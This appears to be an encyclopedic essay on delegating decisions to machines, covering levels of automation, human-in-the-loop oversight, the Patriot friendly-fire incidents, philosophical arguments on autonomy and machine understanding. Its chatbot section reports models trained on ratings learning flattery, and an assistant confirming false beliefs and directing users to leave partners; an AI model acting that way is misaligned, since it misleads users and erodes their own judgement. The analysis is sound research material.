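# Delegating decisions to machines: human choice, machine understanding and the case for human control

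## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

To delegate a decision is to give another person or a machine the authority to make a choice that one could have made oneself. People have always delegated to one another. A patient leaves the choice of anaesthetic to the anaesthetist, and a company lets a purchasing manager sign contracts up to a certain sum. Since the second half of the twentieth century, institutions have also delegated some decisions to computers, which now score loan applicants, control traffic lights and launch interceptor missiles. The newest recipients are AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software, with little step-by-step instruction.

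In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind say that delegating to such agents involves dividing a job and assigning the pieces, but also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome to whoever takes each piece on. They exclude tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine. The most extreme case they consider is a fully autonomous agent, which can pursue sub-goals without asking. People would have to trust such an agent with moral decisions, and the researchers accept that people may never permit this, because today's agents make those decisions poorly. Their definition of delegation is stricter than the plain one. A program can be given authority, in the form of a password and a spending limit, but it is disputed whether it can be given responsibility.

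Authority also differs from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, uses "authority" for the decisions an agent may make and "autonomy" for how independently it makes them in practice. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a firm may authorise software to place every order under $1,000 but still have a clerk check each one. A bank's software may be authorised only to recommend, while staff accept every recommendation it makes.

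### Tools, advice and rules

Someone who uses a tool makes the decision themselves. A driver who turns the wheel chooses the direction, and power steering only supplies force. The difference between using a tool and delegating a decision becomes less clear as the machine fills in more of the detail. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) reports an example from the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, in which the operator of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands but has accepted that the machine will. Greene was commenting on one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which says that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. He wondered what would count as breaking it, since people build every AI system and so have, in some sense, delegated whatever it decides. On his reading, the principle requires people to decide consciously which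 decisions the machine makes. Few would call the placing of a robot's foot a delegated decision, and the minimum complexity that Tomašev and colleagues set for delegation excludes it.

A person who asks for advice still has to make the decision, and nothing happens until they do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, similarly distinguishes the authority to recommend a firewall change from the authority to deploy it. A rough test is whether anything happens if the human does nothing. If not, the machine has only advised. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that several systems known for keeping a "human in the loop" are actually advisory, with a person in control and the AI in support.

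When a rule has already settled a whole class of cases, the person applying it has no decision to make. A loan clerk told to refuse anyone with an unpaid court judgment doesn't decide whether the next such applicant gets a loan, because whoever wrote the rule has delegated only the work of applying it. A decision is delegated only where the rule leaves room for judgement. Most real grants of authority combine fixed rules with judgement. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions approve rules that define a set of permitted acts and leave the choice among them to someone's judgement. It calls the AI version a "delegation envelope". The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must refer the matter to someone with more authority or abstain outside it.

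### How delegations differ

Delegated decisions differ most visibly in how much the machine does. It may inform a person, recommend a course, act unless someone vetoes it, or act alone. The first two make up decision support, in which a person formally decides. Engineers often use a finer scale, the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. A presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, lists them. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 3 the computer offers options and suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person stops it within a set time. By level 8 it acts and reports only if asked.

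Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although the scale treats it as one more increment. At level 5 the machine needs a person's approval, but at level 6 the person has only a veto, so their silence no longer stops the machine.

How far a human can take a decision back depends on whether they can withdraw the machine's authority and whether they can undo what it has already done. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software operate their online accounts, includes the ability to revoke authority in its definition of delegation, because without it delegation starts to look like giving the account away. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that an agent counts as delegated only while someone retains authority over how it pursues its goals. Neither owning the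 system nor being able to shut it down is enough by itself, because an owner who can only shut the agent down has no say in how it does its work.

Undoing what a machine has done is often harder than withdrawing its authority to act. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and want stricter limits on acts that nobody can reverse, such as executing a trade or deleting a database. A company can cancel an agent's password in a second and still never recover money the agent has already spent. Delegation is fully revocable only if the person who delegated can inspect, correct and take back the decision in practice as well as on paper.

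Delegations also differ in whether the person who delegated or someone else bears the result. A traveller who trusts a bad booking program spoils her own holiday, but when a hospital trusts a bad triage program, patients suffer from a choice they had no part in. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that people rarely use the phrase "in the loop" for those a decision is about. Answering for a result is also different from bearing it, since the patient is still injured even if a court makes the hospital pay.

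### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering, where a loop is the circuit that carries sensor readings to a controller and instructions back to the machinery. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop can watch the system and stop it. When the human is *out* of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into these three classes. For aircraft and spacecraft, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) matches each role to the time available. Approving every action suits infrequent decisions, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits work where a person may be too slow to approve each step, and leaving the human out may suit a craft that cannot keep regular contact with an operator.

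Baum and Laux replace the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop with a causal distinction. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs to its end unless they divert it.

The label "on the loop" covers people with very different amounts of time to intervene. Baum and Laux apply it to three modes of oversight, which they call synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. In the synchronous mode, someone who watches a dashboard can stop the decision in front of them. In the asynchronous mode, someone who reads the logs once a week can change only later decisions. In the anticipatory mode, someone who sets limits in advance may never see an individual decision. A single car can combine several arrangements. It may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, reroute around traffic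 unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene, though somebody may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. The label "in the loop" is also used broadly. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) applies it both to a drone operator in a tight control loop and to people in much slower ones.

The labels also don't show what the person knows. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" is informed but not expected to act, while an engineer's control loop carries instructions. Wilson and colleagues argue that talk of a human in the loop confuses the two meanings, so that being informed is mistaken for being in control. They would rather ask who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop by the causal test, but Baum and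 Laux accept that a clerk who clicks without judging provides no oversight.

A person who can only switch a system off is also hard to classify. Under Baum and Laux's definition, that person is on the loop, since stopping the process is one way of intervening. By the standard of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, an agent over which people have no other control is already autonomous. Military terms are similarly inconsistent. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report treats a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is formally on the loop but supervises too little to matter. A follow-up by Human Rights Watch (2013) notes that the US directive on such weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons that operate without any human input and for those under human supervision. The same weapon can therefore have different labels in two documents that describe its operation in the same way.

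### Four cases

| Case | What the machine does | Taking the decision back | Who bears a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Recommends | Easy: the driver ignores it | Mostly the driver |
| Credit score | Informs or recommends, and sometimes settles the matter in effect | The lender can overrule it; the applicant cannot | Mostly the applicant |
| AI agent spending a company's money | Acts alone within limits | Access can end at once; payments may not come back | Mostly the company |
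| Missile defence in automatic mode | Acts unless vetoed | Minutes at most, and never after impact | Troops, civilians and aircrews |

The route planner is the mildest of the four. The driver asked for the route, can leave it at the next junction and usually risks only losing time. According to Conn's article, most people are comfortable letting a program choose the way to a restaurant but would not want it to choose the restaurant. The same planner in a self-driving car is a grade higher, because it acts unless someone vetoes it, rather than only recommending a route.

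The EU's highest court held in the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. How the lender uses the score in practice matters more than the formal procedure, in which a person weighs it with other information before signing a refusal. If loan officers follow the score every time, whoever computes it has made the decision, and the applicant has no authority to overrule it.

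In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user named Alice authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. The paper distinguishes this temporary permission from ownership, which ties the agent to a human who is responsible for it throughout. A company could set the same terms for its finance department. The cap limits the loss and the expiry time limits how long the agent can trade, but neither determines whether the trades are sensible. Greene's worry in Conn's article still applies: "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells a member of staff to solve a problem does not add that they must not spend all the company's money on it, but somebody may have to tell a machine.

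*Toward a Science of Intent* offers one way to write such limits down. An action *a* falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. Because software often has to infer whether an action passes, the paper also gives a version with probabilities:

Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. A firm might accept 90 per cent confidence for an order of stationery but require 99.9 per cent for a supply contract. The estimate on the left is the weak point, because if it comes from the model's own judgement, an overconfident model will be allowed to act in more cases than it should.

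Many firms have not yet written limits down. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that developers bury the choice of what to delegate, and of how control returns to people, in prompts and software settings. The agent may also pass work to other agents. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Accepting liability presumably requires a person or firm with assets behind the agent.

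The missile-defence case is the American Patriot system. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the crew has few chances to influence what it does. Time is short in either mode. Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 3 to 4 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 6 to 7 minutes for another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar. The battery destroyed the jet three minutes later, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

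Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. Hawley recounts that radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. The interceptor found no missile and destroyed a US Navy F-18. By the causal test that officer was in the loop, since nothing could launch without his order, but he did not realise that he was giving approval.

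The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three aircrew deaths in the two incidents. Its task force also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Most of the people protected or killed therefore had no part in choosing the mode. After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in essence removed the system from the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The Air Force was able to revoke the delegation during the war, but saving the Tornado's crew would have required someone to revoke it within three minutes.

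### The questions in dispute

People disagree about three questions in such cases. The first is whether people who let a machine decide lose a choice or only exercise it in another form. The second is whether machines understand enough to decide. This includes whether a system that has never lived a human life can judge well about one, and whether it would need phenomenal experience to do so, that is, to know what it is like to feel pain, grief, fear or love. The third is which decisions people should keep for themselves when lives are at stake, above all in the use of autonomous weapons, and what meaningful human control requires. Under that standard, people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its actions to be theirs.

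## Choice: what people give up when a machine decides for them

Someone who lets a machine decide may get a better result and still feel that they have given something up. The usual name for what they lose is autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by one's own judgement and values. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Making certain choices oneself is valuable apart from how they turn out.
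2. A decision that a machine makes is not the person's own choice.
3. So a person who delegates such a choice to a machine loses something, even when the result is better.

Delegating a choice can be worthwhile even when people lose something by it. The argument covers only "certain choices", which presumably don't include choosing a route around traffic. It also concerns people who delegate decisions about their own lives. People have a different complaint when an institution imposes a machine's decision on them.

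### Which choices are worth making oneself

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was troubled by how readily people treated a simple program as if it were human. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) argues that people had begun in that decade to look for the essence of humanity in feelings instead of intelligence. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. He used "deciding" to mean calculation, which a programmer can eventually write down as a procedure. Choosing takes judgement, which he thought no calculation could replace. He granted that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

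Weizenbaum's line between choosing and calculating is hard to place. If choosing is whatever programs cannot calculate, the line moves each time programs improve. The philosopher Ruth Chang's account of "hard choices" would keep the line fixed however good machines became. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies her account to AI after rejecting two simpler tests for which decisions are unfit to delegate. Kozlovski argues that high stakes don't make a decision unfit, since people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. He also argues that a decision isn't unfit because it is personal. If there is a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, he thinks it would be absurd for them to ignore it because the job is theirs.

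Chang's account focuses on how the options compare. Kozlovski's example is a person choosing between work as an accountant and work as a musician, where only financial security and artistic pleasure count. Accountancy offers more security and music more pleasure. Suppose neither job is better overall. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better of the two. But a raise of $500 a year would make the accounting job better than it was without making it obviously better than music. So the original jobs were not equal, although neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par".

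When options are on a par, the person's reasons do not determine which one to choose. Chang argues that the person can commit to one of them, for instance by becoming someone who puts artistic pleasure ahead of security, and that this commitment creates a new reason. Kozlovski accepts that it would be easy to write an algorithm to pick one of the jobs, but objects that the algorithm would have no right answer to find and that the person would have given up the power to shape who they are.

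The $500 test may prove less than this. Someone who cannot tell whether the music job is worth $3,000 a year more to them or $3,000 less will also be unmoved by $500. In that case one job is better, and the person doesn't know which. A system with enough information about them might find out, and the hard choice would become what Weizenbaum called a decision. Chang therefore also needs to claim that the two jobs would stay on a par for somebody who knew every relevant fact. That is plausible for music and accountancy, but it would be hard to confirm by experiment.

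A person who lets a coin pick music can also commit fully to a musician's life afterward. Kozlovski could answer that such a person has committed to accepting whatever comes up, which is different from caring most about art. Still, they have given up less than his article suggests, because much of what shapes a person happens in the years after the choice.

Whether people value choosing for its own sake is partly an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because people who keep a decision usually also expect a better result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the two motives with a game for money between a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but raised the chance of success, and the players' interests partly conflicted. The principal began with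 the right and stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for them to hand it over.

At that threshold, the principal should be indifferent between keeping control, with the odds that their own effort gives, and letting the agent decide, with the odds that the agent's minimum effort gives. The experimenters later offered these two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and measured the certainty equivalent (CE) of each, which is the sure sum it was worth to the principal.

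Value of the right itself = CE(delegation lottery) − CE(control lottery)

On average, principals gave up control only when the delegation lottery was worth about 17 per cent more than the control lottery. For a principal who cared only about money and risk, the two would be worth the same. A large majority of participants put a positive value on the right to decide.

The choice of project expressed none of the participants' values, so the result goes beyond Chang's theory by showing that people will pay for control even over such choices. But the agent was another person with interests of their own, and part of the premium may reflect a dislike of depending on someone else, which a machine might not provoke. The premium also shows only that people want control. An economist could call the 17 per cent a costly bias, and the first premise needs an argument like Chang's to show that it isn't.

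### Whether a machine's decision is one's own

Two computing pioneers argued over the second premise in the journal *Science* in 1960. One was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. He cited a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, then reviewed its record of past games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that people do not have fully effective control over such machines, even when they made them.

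Wiener thought the speed of machines was dangerous because people may eventually understand everything a machine does and still understand it too late. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener was equally worried about badly specified purposes. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener wrote that if nobody can step in before a machine finishes, its purpose had better be the one people really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

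Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer known for his checkers program, replied that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine has no will. He says its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. His later comments were not much softer. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised one of Wiener's earlier papers as level-headed but called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation an "obsession".

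Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but most of Wiener's case survives even so. A factory without a will can still make far more bottles than its owner wants. Wiener had sometimes written as though machines might rebel. In 1949, in a passage that Vice reprints, he called every degree of independence given to a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". But in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger came from people and was essentially intellectual laziness.

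A learning checkers program makes it hard for Samuel to trace a machine's intentions to its programmer. The programmer writes the rule for adjusting the weights, but the weights themselves come from the games. The resulting moves count as the programmer's intentions only if people intend whatever a procedure produces once they have started it, which would mean that the owner of the bottle factory intended to go bankrupt.

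Language models fit Samuel's description even less well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. The model first learns from a very large amount of text, and developers then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Such ratings can teach a model to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy, even if nobody wrote a rule that calls for flattery. The developers wanted good answers but trained the model on answers that people liked, which is close to Wiener's colourful imitation.

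Even if Samuel were right, his reply would not show that the decision is the user's own. If a machine carries out human intentions, they are the programmer's, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job did not program it. The decision would have to be the user's because of their own part in it, such as setting the goal, understanding the grounds for the answer and being free to reject it. On this view, the second premise is true to a degree, and less true the larger the user's part.

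In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argues that it is not enough for people to choose the ends if machines take care of all the means. He borrows from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel the idea that a master who can achieve nothing without his slave is in effect enslaved too. Wiener had used a similar comparison, writing that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that nobody can be completely both. He added that a clever Greek slave must often have run the affairs of his less intelligent Roman master.

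Employers and patients also choose ends and leave the means to others, and few people think them enslaved. Green answers that a human specialist still knows how to do the job and can explain it, whereas people may be unable to follow what an AI system does. His better argument is that recommendations and nudges are likely to distort the ends themselves. Ends are also hard to fix in advance. Someone who asks a program for "financial security" may learn what they meant only when they see what they would have to give up for it, which they won't see if the program never shows them the options.

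### Choosing to defer

A person can also choose to let somebody else decide. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. A patient who thinks it over and decides to do whatever the doctor orders is using that capacity. On Dworkin's view, a person's autonomy depends much more on how they came to delegate than on how many decisions they still make.

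This shows that delegating can be an autonomous act, but people can still lose something by it. Green goes further and says that a voluntary choice does not excuse dependence on AI. He argues that if we saw someone selling themselves into slavery, we would owe it to them to stop the sale. The comparison fits only irreversible delegation, and it fits badly where the person can inspect and correct the decision. Green also doubts that people give informed consent to such dependence. This is a stronger objection to Dworkin, because reflecting on a choice is worth little if the person does not know what they are choosing.

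Joseph Raz defended deference on other grounds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person or institution normally has legitimate authority over people who would comply better with reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by trying to act on those reasons directly. People who defer have to stop weighing each case afresh. Suppose I judge investments correctly 70 per cent of the time and my adviser does so 90 per cent of the time. If I overrule her whenever we disagree, I always act on my own judgement, so I stay at 70 per cent. I gain only by following her when I think she is wrong. Raz thought this need not be a surrender, because she is helping me follow reasons that I already have.

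Raz later limited the argument, in a 2006 paper, to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. His theory therefore leaves room for the first premise, and the dispute becomes about which matters fall within the limit. Chang's hard choices are obvious candidates for decisions a person should keep, because if reasons do not favour either career, no adviser can be better at following them.

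In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to bind him tighter if he begs for release. He loses control of his ship for a while but gets what he wanted, so giving up options does not always reduce autonomy. However, he has not really delegated a decision to the crew, because they follow a fixed order that leaves no room for judgement. The closest machine equivalent is software that locks a gambler out of betting sites. The plan works only because Ulysses cannot revoke it while the song lasts, so it is an exception to the rule that delegation should be easy to take back.

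A pension default is an ordinary case of delegation. An employer enrols its staff at a set contribution, in a fund that someone else manages, unless they opt out. Delegating the choice of fund is easy to defend by Raz's test, because most workers have reason to want an income in old age, few are good at picking investments, and the mix of shares and bonds has little to do with who they are. Dworkin's reply works less well, because many of the workers never chose to delegate anything and were enrolled because they did nothing. The right to opt out also means little to someone who never read the letter explaining it. If the default is acceptable, the best explanation is that picking a fund is not a choice worth making oneself. How much to save is a more personal matter, because a worker may prefer to spend the money on a child now, and that preference is not a miscalculation.

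Suppose a system could predict happy marriages better than the people getting married. It would meet Raz's main condition, but most people would say that marriage falls outside his limit. One reason, following Chang, is that several possible partners may be on a par. Another is that spouses want to be chosen. A man who learns that his wife married him because a program ranked him first has reason to be disappointed, even if the program was right about everything else. The phrase "apart from how they turn out" in the first premise therefore separates choice from outcome slightly too sharply, because in a marriage the fact that the partners chose each other is part of how things turned out. Couples who accept a match arranged by their families show that people can commit to a partner someone else selected, and Dworkin could count them as autonomous if they endorse the arrangement on reflection.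 A dating service that only suggests people takes away much less choice, since the couple still decide.

### What people hand over to chatbots

People already ask machines what to do about their partners. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Dworkin could accept most of their account of disempowerment. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deference alone doesn't count, and neither does losing the skill of navigating by the stars once one has GPS.

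Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | What happens | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms or invents false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
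| Value judgement | The user hands over moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over value-laden decisions or acts | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Although these shares are small, the researchers estimate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry severe potential for reality distortion. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

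Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health and wellness, and under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. People were handing over judgement mostly on questions about how to live, the questions Chang and Weizenbaum would least want them to delegate.

Among the conversations about actions, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which users asked what to say to a partner or a date, received the whole message and appeared to send it unchanged. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had sent the messages themselves, so in control engineering terms they were in the loop, but they still did not regard the messages as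 theirs. This is some evidence for the second premise, but weaker evidence for the conclusion, because the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and the users may have regretted that outcome more than the loss of authorship. Separating the two would require cases where people regretted a message that worked.

In the conversations about value judgements, users almost always asked Claude for the verdict and rarely objected to it. Claude told some of them that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they must leave. Raz's argument gives little support for deferring to Claude in these cases, because an assistant that has heard one side of a relationship is usually in a worse position to judge it than the person in it.

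Sharma and colleagues examined whether users liked such conversations, using more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that a distorted action or value judgement had actually occurred, since users often expressed regret in those transcripts. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive answer.

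Developers can use ratings like these to train preference models, which predict what people will like and steer the assistant towards it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 artificial conversations that might invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. A standard preference model then picked the best of up to 32 responses to each. The responses it picked were disempowering about as often as the unselected ones.

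Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A thumbs up shows that the user liked being told what to do, but Dworkin's defence of delegation requires that they would still endorse their choice to ask after thinking it over.

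## Understanding: whether a machine can grasp human experience

People who object to a machine's decision about them often say that it cannot understand them. They may mean that it has no phenomenal experience, so it does not know what grief or fear is like. They may instead mean that it handles words as symbols without grasping what they mean, or that it cannot predict people's feelings or respond to them well. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A fraudster may predict exactly how a widow will react to a letter without feeling anything for her. A dog presumably feels fear, but it cannot predict how its owner will feel about losing her job.

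### Experience

The claim about experience owes most to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine having webbed arms and sensing the world by echo, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Nagel argued that physical descriptions of a bat leave out what life is like for it. By the same reasoning, a machine could store every published account of grief and still not know what grief is like.

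Nagel's argument doesn't show that machines feel nothing. He was sure that bats have experiences, but argued that people cannot know what those experiences are like. He thought we could imagine robots that behave like people and feel nothing, but he allowed in a footnote that anything complex enough to behave like a person might in fact have experiences.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that some machines would have conscious experience. Suppose a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she still says that her toothache hurts. If chips cannot support experience, either the pain vanishes with a single replacement, which seems arbitrary, or it fades while she sincerely insists it is as bad as ever. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the pain would remain.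 His argument applies to machines that copy the organisation of a brain, so it leaves open whether language models, which don't, feel anything.

The British mathematician Alan Turing had answered the claim about experience much earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. Nobody could be sure that other people think either, so people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine about its sonnet, such as why nobody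 wants to be compared to a winter's day, and thought that good enough answers would persuade most doubters. He accepted that consciousness holds some mystery, but he didn't think it had to be solved before anyone could answer whether a machine can do well in the game.

People have more evidence than conversation when they extend this convention to one another, because they also share the same kind of brain and body. Conversation is weaker evidence for a language model than Turing expected, because developers train it on text full of talk about feelings, and it would probably produce such talk whether or not it felt anything. People are also easy to convince, as Weizenbaum found with ELIZA, a program that only looked for keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation* describes how it could respond to the word "everybody" by asking whom in particular the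 user was thinking of.

### Meaning

The best-known argument that machines handle symbols without understanding them is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than this, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

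The systems reply holds that the man in the room is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what a single character meant. Defenders can say that a process running in someone's head may have abilities that the person lacks, much as a simulated games console on a laptop can run games that the laptop's own operating system cannot open. The intuition that nothing in the room understands may also be unreliable, because a rulebook that could answer any question in Chinese would be too large to imagine.

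Language models differ from Searle's Chinese room. Their rules come from training instead of a human author, and many models learn from images and sound as well as text, which gives their words some connection to the things they refer to. Searle considered a room attached to a camera and replied that the man inside would receive the pictures as more symbols.

The dispute about meaning matters less for delegation than it seems to, because Searle's argument gives no reason to expect bad decisions from machines. He stipulates that the answers from the Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's. If he is right, a machine could understand nothing and still give excellent advice.

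### Prediction and skill

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did expect machines to perform badly. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people don't follow rules. An experienced driver notices the child near the kerb and ignores the colour of the parked cars, without consulting a list of what matters. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing among other people. A programmer who tries to write the skill down as rules needs more rules for when to apply each one, and so on without end.

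Dreyfus was criticising the AI of the time, which mostly relied on facts and rules that programmers had stated explicitly, and attempts to write down common sense in that form made slow progress. Like Samuel's checkers program, but on a much larger scale, a neural network instead adjusts its own weights in response to examples. Such networks have learned to recognise faces, play Go and hold conversations without programmers writing rules for how to do so. Their success supports Dreyfus's view that explicit rules are limited, but it counts against his view that intelligence depends on having a body, since language models don't have one. Dreyfus argued in a 1992 edition of his book that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their bodies, needs and goals. Unlike Nagel's and Searle's claims, this one has consequences that researchers can test.

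### Weizenbaum's argument and McCarthy's reply

Weizenbaum drew on all three claims when he argued that computers should not judge human affairs. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he quotes his own book as saying that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But because a computer learns about the world through experiences that differ from a human's, he concluded that its intelligence must always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

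*When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes Weizenbaum's book on two kinds of knowledge. People know some things because they have a human body. The knowledge in a comforting touch, for example, is partly physical, and acquiring it "involves having a hand to say the very least". People learn other things only because other people have treated them as human beings. Weizenbaum thought that any description of such knowledge in symbols must lose something essential. He accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right, but he therefore held that they reach them on grounds that no human being should accept.

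Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, condensed the book into an informal argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, gives it roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe.
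3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

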